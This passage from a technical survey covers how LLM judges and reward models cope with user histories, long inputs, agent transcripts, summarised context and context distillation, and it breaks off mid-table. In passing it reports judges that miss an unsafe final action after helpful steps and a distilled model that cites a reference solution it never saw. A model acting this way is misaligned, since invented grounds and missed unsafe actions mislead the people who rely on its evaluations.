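where k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal values for the chosen and rejected responses, v is a learned direction associated with higher scores, and η sets the size of the change. New responses that resemble the chosen one then tend to score higher. Swapping the labels reverses the change, so the model can't ignore them. On the dataset where history in the prompt had given the smaller model 53% accuracy, this method reached 75%. Both models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones may learn more from a history in the prompt.

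Mismatch therefore seems to explain much of the trouble fine-tuned judges have with references and new templates, since training on varied inputs largely solves it. It explains less of the trouble with user histories, because training may stop a history from doing harm, but the evaluator can still fail to infer what it implies. A developer who trains an evaluator with histories should include examples without them, then swap the labels in some test histories to see whether the verdicts change.

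To measure how much of Ma and colleagues' original result was due to mismatch, someone would need to train the reward model twice on the same pairs, once with the users' raw posts and once without. Both versions would then judge new pairs with and without the posts. If mismatch was the cause, the posts should reduce accuracy only for the version trained without them.

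## Input length

Most tests of evaluators on long inputs can't show whether length itself does harm, because their long and short items also differ in task and difficulty. Experiments that change only the length test models on solving problems rather than on judging.

### Long-RewardBench

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, a set of 1,900 tests with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, or very roughly 100,000 words. They took tasks such as summarising, coding and answering questions from existing long-document collections and gathered responses from several language models. They judged which response was better using an automatic measure, such as word overlap with a known good answer. In 1,000 of the tests the evaluator picks the better of two responses, and in the other 900 it ranks two, three or four.

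They first tested four generative evaluators on questions about a single document and on synthetic reasoning problems. With less than 1,000 tokens of context, most did well, and one was right on nearly all the document questions. At about 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50%, and none stayed consistently above 50% at greater lengths. The two 70-billion-parameter models did little better than Qwen3-8B.

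Tang and colleagues describe this as close to random guessing, but guessing can't explain the lowest scores. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on the reasoning problems at 128,000 tokens, where tossing a coin would score about 50%. An output with no usable verdict counts as an error, so if v is the share of outputs with a valid verdict and a is the accuracy of those verdicts, then

score = v × a.

A model that gives a valid verdict half the time and is right in 80% of those cases scores 40%, although its judgment is far better than chance. A score of zero most likely means that the model stopped producing usable verdicts.

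The next table gives accuracy on pairs from all the tasks in the benchmark.

| Evaluator | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias 8B | 41% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 48% | 35% | 23% | 45% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 60% | 45% | 33% | 46% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61% | 57% | 60% | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 49% | 58% | 57% | 65% | 81% |

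OffsetBias has zeros in the table because its context window is only 8,000 tokens. The table also shows that 4,000 tokens is not a limit for every model, since Llama 3.3 was right on three quarters of the pairs at that length and two other models did best at 128,000.

These two models probably improved because the mix of tests changed with input length. Across the whole benchmark, questions about a single document make up 4% of the tests at 4,000 tokens and 45% at 128,000. Safety tests fall from 24% at 4,000 tokens to zero above 16,000. In half of the pairs, both responses came from the same model, and the researchers made one worse, for example by cutting the document it was based on. These pairs all have long contexts, and some may be easy to judge.

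Tang and colleagues found two common kinds of failure in the evaluators' outputs. Some outputs didn't follow the required format or judged the responses without using the context. Others gave a verdict for one response after an explanation that favoured the other. An evaluator that makes the second mistake has often assessed the responses correctly, so a builder who sees accuracy fall on long inputs should count invalid and self-contradictory outputs before concluding that the model can't judge them.

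### Extending the window and retraining

Tang and colleagues tried two ways to enlarge the context window of Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a judge with a window of 32,000 tokens. One was YaRN, which rescales how the model represents token positions and needs no training, and the other was ordinary fine-tuning on long texts. Both helped somewhat on long inputs but clearly lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark with short inputs.

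They then developed their own training method in two stages. The first stage needs long examples with reliable verdicts, which are hard to get because even strong models misjudge very long inputs. The researchers got around this by having a strong model judge a short version of each example:

1. Weaker models answer a question from a long context that mixes relevant passages with distracting material. Their responses vary in quality.
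2. The researchers identify the passages needed to judge the responses and set the rest of the context aside.
3. A stronger model judges the responses using only those passages, the question and a known good answer.
4. The researchers put the discarded text back until the context reaches the target length.
5. The evaluator learns to give the stronger model's judgment when it reads the full-length version.

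The training data also includes ordinary short examples so that the evaluator keeps its existing skills. The second stage deals with explanations that contradict the verdict. Several strong models score each response separately, and the scores they agree on most decide which response is better. The evaluator then learns to prefer explanations that fit this verdict over those that don't.

After both stages, Qwen3-8B's overall score on Long-RewardBench rose from 31.3 to 43.9. Tang and colleagues put random choice at 37.5, but this may be too low. For the ranking tests, they used the chance of getting the whole order right, although their stated measure counts each response in the right position. A random ranking of N responses puts one in the right place on average, for a score of 1/N. This would raise the random score for the whole benchmark to about 43.4, barely below the trained model's.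 The improvement is much clearer on pairs, where accuracy rose from about 41% to 61%.

Some of the gain may come from better formatting. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on pairs rose from 25% to 87%. This could happen without any improvement in judgment if the untrained model gave a valid verdict on 29% of the pairs and was right on 87% of those. The same training data improved two scalar reward models by only about 2 points. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the models' already high accuracy and the modest amount of data. It also fits the formatting explanation, since scalar models always return a number and so can't make formatting errors.

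The training lowered scores on short inputs by different amounts. Qwen3-8B fell from 81.5% to 78.1% on RewardBench, while Con-J barely changed there (84.4% to 84.3%) and rose from 27.5 to 43.7 on the long benchmark. Tang and colleagues also used the trained Con-J to choose training data. They had a model write two responses to each of 4,000 long prompts, then trained that model on the response Con-J scored higher, which improved its performance on other long-document tasks. Using an ordinary short-input reward model to choose the responses was not effective.

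### Long contexts with long responses

The response also adds to the input length. Xu and colleagues looked at both context length and response length in their benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench. They made its 2,000 pairs either from existing human annotations or by having a strong model write or alter a response so that it failed on one criterion. The contexts average about 1,000 tokens, much shorter than most in Long-RewardBench, but the benchmark is still hard. The best of the 20 models in 2025, OpenAI's o1, had a consistent accuracy of 55.3%, and the best specialised judge, SFRJudge-70B, had 51.4%.

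The table shows consistent accuracy averaged over six strong judges. The rows give the length of the context and the columns the average length of the two responses, both in tokens. Random choice would score 25%.

| Context | Responses up to 32 | Up to 64 | Up to 128 | Up to 256 | Over 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 256 | 57% | 50% | 58% | 33% | 58% |
| Up to 512 | 55% | 53% | 50% | 52% | 37% |
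| Up to 768 | 51% | 52% | 49% | 41% | 14% |
| Up to 1,024 | 43% | 48% | 48% | 38% | 12% |
| Over 1,024 | 64% | 70% | 52% | 36% | 21% |

With the shortest responses, longer contexts did not clearly reduce accuracy, which was highest with the longest contexts. With the longest responses, accuracy fell from 58% to 21% as the context grew. Xu and colleagues conclude that the effects of context length and response length compound each other, and that long responses generally matter more.

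However, the mix of tasks differs from cell to cell, which could produce much of the pattern. Pairs that test conciseness have the longest responses, averaging 199 tokens compared with 64 to 106 for the other groups. They were also the hardest for judges, with an average accuracy of 21%. Pairs in which one response wrongly refuses to answer have long contexts and were the easiest, at 64%. Even if length had no effect, accuracy would be low in cells with many conciseness pairs and high in cells with many wrong refusals.

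The scores of 12% and 14% are also well below chance, which confusion alone wouldn't explain. The same six judges did worst when the worse response was at least 128 tokens longer than the better one, so a preference for long responses probably explains part of the apparent effect of input length.

### Padding with the evidence held fixed

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of input length alone on simple sums, school maths, multiple-choice questions and coding. They split each problem into evidence, such as the values of 50 variables, and a question, such as the sum of three of them, then added as many as 30,000 tokens of padding. The table gives the accuracy that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B lost at the full length.

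| Padding | Where the evidence was | Loss at 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | Before the padding | 24 points for Llama on multiple-choice questions |
| Blank spaces | Before the padding | 7 to 48 points |
| Blank spaces | After the padding, next to the question | Up to 20 points |
| Tokens hidden from the model | Before the padding | 8 to 50 points |

In a separate run with the essays, Llama could repeat the text of 970 out of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, as it could without padding, so the models didn't simply lose track of the evidence.

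One possible mechanism is attention. As a language model processes each token, it gives the tokens it has already read weights that add up to 1. The weight of a token is proportional to eˢ, where s is a score for how relevant the model finds it. If n evidence tokens each score s and m padding tokens each score t, the evidence receives

n eˢ / (n eˢ + m eᵗ)

of the total weight. With 200 evidence tokens and a difference of 5 between the scores, that is 94% when there are 2,000 tokens of padding but only 50% when there are 30,000. Each padding token gets very little weight, but together they dilute the evidence. (A real model computes many sets of weights, and some may stay concentrated on the evidence.)

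The other mechanism is position. A model also represents how far apart tokens are, and may handle large distances badly because of how positions were distributed in training. Du and colleagues favour this explanation.

The experiments suggest that both diluted attention and the distance between the evidence and the question matter. Accuracy fell when the padding was hidden, which dilution can't explain because the model couldn't give the padding any weight, but the evidence was still far from the question. Accuracy also fell when the evidence was next to the question, where the distance was small but the blank spaces could still take up attention.

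Tang and colleagues identified influential passages by measuring how much each token affects an evaluator's output, and found that attention went largely to less relevant text. This suggests misplaced attention, which fits the first mechanism, but it doesn't show that the misplaced attention caused the wrong verdicts.

Larger commercial models mostly lost less. When the padding was blank spaces, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 lost up to 11 points on coding but gained 6 to 9 on school maths. Claude's results include a 68-point loss on multiple-choice questions, but its results for two unrelated tasks are identical, so at least some of its results are probably wrong.

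A judge that reads a long source before the response faces the same two difficulties. How much they matter probably depends on what the judge has to do to reach a verdict. Du and colleagues' problems often require several steps of reasoning, whereas checking a claim may only require finding one sentence. When Kumar and colleagues added ten irrelevant documents to the true source, their judge still found 87% of the errors. When Liu and colleagues removed unrelated turns from long conversations, false alarms hardly changed. Long inputs may hurt judges more when they have to combine several facts or work out the answer themselves.

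Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model repeats the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a new prompt containing only that evidence. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a different long-document test. The method is riskier for a judge, because the second step can't catch an error if the first step leaves out the sentence that contradicts the response.

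### Newer judges on the same benchmark

More recent models do much better on long inputs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested current judges on 243 pairs from Long-RewardBench. The judges included ordinary language models and decision models such as Jev and Kev-4B, which return a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. The table covers the 216 pairs short enough for Kev-4B, with the number of pairs at each length in brackets.

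| Judge | 4K (59) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 77.8% |
| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% |

GPT-5.6 shows no clear decline up to 32,000 tokens, so longer inputs don't necessarily do much harm. The nine pairs at 64,000 tokens are too few to support a conclusion. Kev-4B matched the much larger models at 4,000 tokens but scored about 19 points lower at 8,000. The results for the two Claude models are harder to interpret because the margin of error is about 10 points even with 59 pairs.

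Opus was less accurate overall than GPT-5.6, but it may not be worse at reading long texts. The benchmark's labels come partly from measures such as word overlap, and a careful judge will sometimes have good reason to disagree with those labels.

This test counted failed calls as errors. The decision model d1-ultra has a 32,000-token context window and gave no verdict on 92 of the 243 pairs. It was right on 73.8% of the pairs it did answer, but its reported accuracy was 45.9%. A builder who saw only the reported accuracy might reject a judge that would work well on shorter inputs.

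### Agent transcripts

Transcripts of AI agents' work, which include the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, are among the longest inputs that judges now receive. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had evaluators choose the better of two transcripts for the same task. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. Accuracy fell more steeply for LLM judges, which read both transcripts in one prompt, than for reward models.

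The researchers suggest that reading two transcripts at once doubles the load. This is plausible, but the evidence for the drop above 32,000 tokens is weak. The longest single transcript has fewer than 30,000 tokens and most are far shorter, so only a few pairs can exceed 32,000 combined. Long transcripts also tend to come from harder tasks. Some of the judges' mistakes had more to do with what happened earlier in the transcript than with its length. For example, judges often failed to penalise an unsafe final action when it followed many helpful ones.

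Scoring transcripts separately would roughly halve the input, but judges can find it harder to score a response alone than to compare two, as Liu and colleagues found with personalised responses.

Cutting the transcript down to the agent's final reply is a worse solution. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into the records of a simulated support desk, including four types that left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, but its input was identical with and without the fault, so it must have flagged the corresponding clean runs equally often. When shown the steps and told to check each one, the same model caught all of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. The new instruction may explain some of the improvement, but no instruction could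 have enabled the judge to detect these faults from the request and reply alone.

Some transcripts are too long for a judge to accept. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) asked judges to assess every step taken by agents operating a computer, sometimes over hundreds of steps with many screenshots. Several models returned errors because the request was too large, contained too many images or exceeded the context window.

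Builders often shorten transcripts to avoid this. In a test on 292 records of web agents, Subramanian limited the reasoning at each step to 400 characters and the final page to 12,000. When the language-model judges declared success, they were right 77–89% of the time, but they recognised only 35–65% of the successful runs. The test did not include full transcripts, so it is unclear whether the shortening caused the missed successes. Judging a sample of transcripts both shortened and in full would show whether the missing text matters.

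A test on long transcripts should also check that the judge found the actual fault. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on long conversations and gives credit only if the judge chooses the better conversation, identifies the turn with the flaw and names the type of flaw. A judge that guesses, or whose explanation doesn't match its verdict, scores much lower under this rule than under ordinary accuracy.

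## Selecting and summarising the context

Instead of giving an evaluator the full text unchanged, a builder can mark it up, select parts of it, or replace it with something shorter, such as a summary or a list of criteria. Each option changes the text more than the one before, which creates more chances to lose the fact that decides the verdict.

### Marking and selecting parts of a source

Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 166 RAGTruth answers, giving it the same sources in several forms. They also gave it the question and a set of typed requirements defining an error.

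| Form of the source | Errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Full text with numbered sentences, citation required | 92.2% | 2.88 |
| Only the three sentences nearest each claim | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Evidence graph written out as text | 97.9% | 18.39 |

Only 33 of the answers were free of errors, so the first three rows correspond to totals of 111, 95 and 123 false alarms. With one judge and a single run, the differences between them might not hold up in a repeat. The graph produced about 607 false alarms, and that difference is much too large to be noise.

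Numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite them keeps the whole source and makes the judge's complaints easier for a person to check. But a claim that appears nowhere in the source has no contradicting sentence to cite, so the prompt should let the judge answer that no sentence supports the claim.

When the judge saw only the three sentences nearest each claim, which made up 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source (0.908 / 0.927). False alarms rose slightly, perhaps because the support for some claims was in sentences the judge didn't see. In the earlier example of ten criteria checked in separate calls against a 10,000-token source, cutting the source to 11% would reduce the input from 105,500 tokens to 16,500.

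Selection didn't fix the judge's trouble with long documents. On HaluEval summaries, showing only the five most relevant pieces of each document changed balanced accuracy from 0.692 to 0.680, with an interval for the change from 7 points worse to 4 points better. Truncating a prompt at the end of the context window is cruder because it ignores relevance. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* reports that the loss from truncation was often substantial for judges with short windows and smaller for those with long ones.

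A random selection of the context is sometimes enough. When models revised their IFEval responses using a judge's feedback, the share of requirements met fell by 12.0 points when the judge was given none of the requirements. It rose by 4.2 points when the judge was given a random 63% of them and by 4.8 points when it was given them all. If a word limit is left out, the judge won't check it, but the omission gives it no reason to mark a short response wrong. Leaving out user history is more dangerous because it can make a sound response look invented.

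### Turning the source into a graph

A separate checking system produced the evidence graph in the table. The system uses a small model to estimate whether one text follows from another. The graph links each claim in an answer to sentences in the source, with labels for support and conflict. Fixed rules then determine which patterns count as errors.

On its own, this system found 92.7% of the errors in 390 RAGTruth answers, with 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 91.5% and 7.5 for Gemini reading the source. But when Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini the graph as text, false alarms rose to 5.5 times their level with the full source. Gemini may have flagged an error for every weak link in the graph, including many that the system's own rules would have ignored.

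A builder who has such a checker could therefore run it alongside the judge and compare their verdicts, instead of pasting its output into the prompt. But the checker isn't suitable for every task. It flagged 92% of the correct HaluEval summaries, apparently because it treats paraphrases as unsupported.

### Having the judge restate the source

The judge can also restate the source in its own words before giving a verdict. On HaluEval summaries, this lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665 (a drop of 3.5 points, interval 1.3 to 5.7), although an automatic check found most of the restatements faithful. It made no detectable difference on HaluEval questions, which come with much shorter texts.

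The extra writing may distract the judge or commit it to an early interpretation of the document. Lost information is probably not the main cause of the drop in accuracy, because restating the rubric loses nothing from the source and lowered accuracy at least as much.

Restating was riskier when the judge had no source. The judge caught 65% of false answers, down from 83%, and also rejected fewer correct ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge reconstructed the facts and then confirmed its own reconstruction.

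### Inferring criteria from a user's history

Shortening a user's history isn't enough, because old posts don't state what the user wants from the next answer. Ma and colleagues trained a separate model, called a planner, to infer this. Each training example contains a question, the user's earlier posts and the points the user wanted an answer to cover. The planner learns to write those points, one token at a time, from the question and the posts.

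For a new request q from a user with post history u, the planner writes a list of likely criteria, R̂ = P(q, u). A scalar reward model then scores a response y as r(q, R̂, y), so it receives the criteria but not the posts. A generative model uses the same list to compare two responses.

Giving the reward models a short list of criteria instead of the user's ten old posts recovered the accuracy they had lost with the raw posts. In many cases they also did better than with no information about the user. The models had no extra training for this format, so an ordinary reward model seems to find a short list easier to use than the posts themselves.

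The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the user's history. The training examples came from LaMP-QA, which has 24,333 training questions in the three subjects tested and also supplied the criteria behind the benchmark's responses. A planner could learn from this training what people on these sites usually want, and then write useful criteria from the question alone. Running the planner with another user's posts, or with none, would separate the effect of the training from that of the user's history.

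With the true criteria, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 97.8–99.1% of the time, 23 to 25 percentage points more than without user information. These figures are only a rough guide to how much the inferred criteria could still miss, because Gemini also had the posts, and a weaker reward model might make many mistakes even with a perfect list of criteria.

One likely problem is that the planner's lists are too short. The training examples have about three criteria each, while the test questions have nearly five. If the planner learned to write about three, it would cover only about 60% of the test criteria even if everything it wrote was right.

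A plausible but wrong criterion can also reverse a verdict. The doctoral student who was bored with the PhD wanted advice on talking to the supervisor, but had also written about an interest in computing. If the planner had written "bring in the student's computing interests" instead, that criterion would have favoured the rejected response, which recommended doing so.

### What models leave out when they write criteria

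Criteria that models write for ordinary requests, without a user's history, have similar gaps. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised judging accuracy by an average of 27% on 1,147 difficult pairs. The model-written rubrics tended to cover format and length but leave out unstated requirements, such as whether the task was feasible or safe. Using more computation to write them didn't close the gap.

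*RubricBench* (2026) measured what share of the human criteria each method recovered. The best method recovered 53.8%, probably because it started from general criteria that people had written. In one example, a user asked for a program that couldn't be built as described. The human rubric required the response to acknowledge this, while the model's rubric checked for particular software libraries. The judge using the model's rubric rejected the honest response because code was missing and accepted one that only looked complete.

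*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) distinguishes criteria that a model never generated from those it generated but left off the final list, and identifies selection as the main limit. A builder could generate many candidate criteria and have a person choose among them. Giving the judge all the candidates is less promising, since Kumar and colleagues' list of 25 requirement types caused many false alarms.

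### Summaries in place of the conversation

Liu and colleagues directly tested summaries as judge input. In their "evidence-first" method, they first prompt a model to list every preference or constraint that could matter to the request, along with where the user expressed it and whether it still holds. A second prompt, for the verdict, contains this list, the request and the response, but not the conversation.

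In a second method, the judge kept the whole conversation and filled in a table before giving its verdict. For each fact about the user, the judge recorded whom it concerned, where it applied, whether it was current, how strong it was, and whether the response should ignore it, take it into account or be bound by it.

The first three columns of figures give the share of errors recognised with the whole conversation and an ordinary prompt, with the list alone, and with the conversation and the table. The last three give the false alarm rates in the same order.

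| Judge | Errors, conversation | Errors, list | Errors, table | False alarms, conversation | False alarms, list | False alarms, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 60.3% | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.1% |
| GLM-5 | 64.3% | 65.8% | 62.5% | 12.2% | 16.1% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.5% | 65.0% | 54.8% | 10.9% | 16.4% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0% | 42.4% | 18.1% | 2.5% | 6.0% | 1.5% |

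The list made all four judges more likely to object, whether or not there was an error. Average balanced accuracy hardly changed, at 72.1% with the list and 71.9% with the conversation. That is disappointing for anyone hoping that a summary would improve judgment, but encouraging for someone who mainly wants a shorter input. (The full conversation still has to go through the first prompt, so the method saves money only if several verdicts can share one list.)

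The table made the judges more lenient, and average balanced accuracy fell to 69.5%. The format may not be the only reason, because the prompt also told the judge not to assume that the response contained an error. DeepSeek did worse on both measures. Filling in a table doesn't seem to help much if the judge misjudges how strongly a preference applies, since it will enter the same mistake in the table.

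The list also seems to have worked better than the relevant turns alone. The false alarm rate averaged about 17% with the list and was 24.0% with only those turns and the request, though the comparison is rough because the 24.0% figure includes a fifth judge. The list may have worked better because whoever writes it has read the whole conversation and can note that a preference is out of date or belongs to someone else, which an isolated quotation often doesn't show.

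### Descriptions of the user

A general description of a user is shorter than a list written for one request, but it can lose more information. Ryan and colleagues had Llama models read a user's past choices between responses and write a persona, a short account of what the user seems to prefer. The models then predicted new choices from the persona, from selected past choices, or from both.

| Shown to the judge | Chatbot Arena, 8 billion parameters | Chatbot Arena, 70 billion | PRISM, 8 billion | PRISM, 70 billion |
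|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Both | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |

The largest model did no better with the persona than with no information, while the past choices helped it on both datasets. Adding the persona to the choices brought no further improvement. The margin of error is about 4 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.25 on PRISM, so the persona's apparent benefit for the smaller model is uncertain.

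Writing a persona requires settling on one explanation for each of the user's choices. If a user picked a short, friendly answer over a long, formal one, the reason could have been its length, its tone or something in its content. A capable judge that sees the past choices themselves can consider all three explanations and decide which one fits the new request. If it sees only a persona such as "prefers brief answers", it can't tell that tone or content might have been the reason.

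When the 8-billion-parameter model wrote personas using instructions that the researchers had optimised with the 70-billion-parameter model, its accuracy with the persona alone rose from 57.4% to 59.2% on Chatbot Arena and from 53.7% to 55.0% on PRISM.

### From a history to a verdict

One of Liu and colleagues' conversations shows how a small omission can change a verdict. A user looking for a gift says the total must be under $80 and the gift must work with Android because nobody in the household owns an Apple device. The user later asks for the best options for a father who isn't good with technology. The faulty response recommends well-reviewed, easy-to-use Android devices that cost between $129 and $249.

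A good list of criteria for this request would be:

1. The total price must be under $80.
2. The device must work with Android.
3. Someone who isn't good with technology should find it easy to use.

The response meets the second and third criteria but clearly fails the first, so a judge that checks each one will reject it. Now suppose a summary says only "The user's family uses Android, and the father isn't good with technology." The judge has no reason to object to the price, and the attention to Android makes the response look well personalised, so it will probably pass.

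The same summary could also cause a false alarm. If a sound response recommends a $65 device "to stay within your $80 budget", the judge may conclude that the assistant invented the budget, because the summary doesn't mention one.

A summary can mislead a judge even if it omits only part of a requirement. "The user is careful with money" leaves out the spending limit, so a judge could reasonably accept $129 as a modest price. "Prefers Android" turns a requirement into a preference. Summaries should therefore keep exact figures and the user's own words for anything binding, preferably with the turn number so someone can check it.

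Training a model to write useful summaries doesn't necessarily prevent such losses. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes summaries trained to help predict what users will do. When the reward was the probability a model assigned to the correct prediction, the summaries focused on the user's activities and left out most of the information from other sources. Summaries trained this way tend to omit details that only slightly improve the average prediction. For example, a peanut allergy is irrelevant to most requests but determines the verdict when the user asks about food.

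Liu and colleagues' test with deleted turns gives a rough idea of how reliable a summary has to be. Their judges got both responses in a pair right 64% of the time with the whole conversation, 39% with none of it and 20% when only the relevant turns were missing. Suppose a summary keeps the decisive fact in a share k of cases, and the judge then does as well as with the whole conversation. If it does as badly as with the deleted turns in the other cases, the summary is better than no history when

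64k + 20(1 − k) > 39,

which means k above about 43%. A summary that keeps the fact 90% of the time would give about 60%, a few points less than the whole conversation. A judge may trust a summary more or less than a conversation with gaps, so a builder should measure these rates directly. The simplest way is to have a person mark the decisive fact in a sample of histories, count how many summaries keep it, and compare the verdicts on those items with the verdicts on the rest.

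## Context distillation

Context distillation removes the context from the input altogether, whereas a summary only shortens it. It trains a student model to behave without the context as a teacher model behaves with it. The teacher can be the same model or a different one. For a judge that applies the same 2,000-token policy to every 500-token response, this would cut the input by 80%. If each response also needs its own 10,000-token source, that source has to stay in the input, and the reduction is only 16%.

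Ryan and colleagues reused a large model's optimised instructions with a smaller model. This differs from context distillation because the smaller model still read the instructions as part of its input.

### The method

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their 4,600-word prompt of invented conversations made a language model more helpful and less toxic, but it took up much of the context window. Training the model on the prompt's text would not have had the same effect as putting that text in its context. For example, a model given the numbers 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but training on that list would only teach it that such lists are common.

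Askell and colleagues instead trained the student to match the teacher's predictions. For an evaluator, the loss to minimise is

L(θ) = E[KL(p_T(· | x, c) ‖ p_θ(· | x))],

where x is the request and response, c is the context, p_T and p_θ are the teacher's and the student's output probabilities, and E is the average over training items. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

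KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)).

If the teacher gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.6, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23. It falls to zero when the student also gives 0.9.

The original distilled student performed nearly as well as its prompted teacher. People comparing the two preferred the teacher about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence of some loss from distillation.

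*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) generalized the method. Its student can keep a short prompt, and it can learn to give the teacher's final answer without the reasoning that led to it. In one test on ten language tasks, the teacher read instructions and examples while the student saw only the raw input. Training raised the student's score for word overlap with the correct answers from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. The student gained about three quarters of the benefit of the extra context with an input one eleventh as long.

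In more recent work, the student often learns from its own outputs. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has the student write a response without the context, then compares its probabilities at each token with those of a teacher that has the context. This trains the student on the mistakes it makes. The method uses reverse KL divergence, which mainly penalises the student for producing outputs to which the teacher assigns low probability.

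### Distilling a rubric into a judge

For an evaluator with a fixed rubric, the procedure would be:

1. Collect requests and responses like those the judge will see in use, including borderline ones.
2. Have the teacher judge them with the full rubric, and save its probabilities as well as its verdicts.
3. Filter out verdicts that trusted labels show to be wrong. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, did this when they trained a generative reward model, keeping a teacher's evaluation only if its final preference matched the label in the dataset.
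4. Train the student on the same items without the rubric.
5. Test the student on held-out items against the teacher with the rubric and the untrained model without it. Then change a rule, relabel the items it affects and test again.

A scalar reward model can also be the student. The two outcomes are then "A is better" and "B is better", and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the student's scores for A and B into a probability for each outcome.

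The test should include a second student whose teacher never saw the rubric, because distillation can improve a model for other reasons. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) reports this control on reasoning problems. A Qwen model kept much of its improvement when the teacher had no reference solution. Giving the teacher the solution raised accuracy by only about 0.6 points more, which could be chance.

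### Context that varies

A student can learn a policy that is the same for every item, but not information that changes from item to item and can't be inferred from the input. Suppose half of users prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, and a judge has to choose between two responses that differ only in length. A teacher given each user's profile could be right every time. The student gets the same input for every user, so its accuracy is 50%. If 70% of users prefer short answers, the student can reach 70% by always choosing the short one, but it is then wrong for the other 30%.

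Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, prove a general version of this. With the loss above, the best possible student gives the teacher's average over the contexts that might accompany an input:

p*(v | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) p_T(v | x, c).

The remaining loss equals the mutual information between the teacher's verdict and the context, given the input x. This measures how much the context reveals about the verdict beyond what x does. A larger student or longer training can't reduce it. If users are split evenly and the teacher is always certain, the remaining loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

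A student that can solve a maths problem doesn't need the reference answer, and it can often guess part of a rubric written for a particular request. It can't guess a user's allergy or what a particular article says, so user histories and source documents should normally stay in the input. However, a student might absorb a document that applies to every item, such as a company handbook.

Training on context that varies can also do harm. Yang and colleagues gave a teacher the reference solutions to reasoning problems, and the student began to cite a "reference solution" it had never seen. These citations became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 20 and then fell. They didn't test judges, but a judge trained this way on source documents might learn to complain that a response contradicts "the source" when the judge hasn't been given one.

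### Errors the student inherits

The student copies the teacher's correct verdicts and its mistakes, including those the context caused. When Snell and colleagues distilled written explanations of why example answers were right or wrong, the student tended to gain most on the tasks where the explanations had helped the teacher most (a correlation of 0.75 over ten tasks). Distilling a rubric therefore probably won't help if the judge does no better with the rubric in its prompt.

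A builder can delete a long checklist from a judge's prompt if it causes false alarms, as Kumar and colleagues' list of requirement types did. But if a student model has already learned from that judge's verdicts, the builder would also have to retrain the student.

Filtering removes only the errors that can be detected from the labels, and it can leave gaps in the training data. Suppose a rubric makes the teacher reject most long responses, including sound ones. Filtering discards the wrong rejections, so the student sees many long responses that fail and few that pass, and may learn to reject long responses too. Comparing the training items before and after filtering would show which kinds have disappeared.

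### Tests on safety classifiers

There is little direct evidence on how distilled evaluators compare with evaluators that keep the context. Ye and colleagues compared the two using models that detect hateful or offensive text. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same datasets and a version of the same code. In both studies, each student started as a copy of its teacher, and the test set had about 500 items.

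Ye and colleagues report the average of each student's three best checkpoints (versions saved during training), while Wang and colleagues report the average of the last three.

| Checkpoints | Model | No prompt | Prompt in the input | Distilled, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
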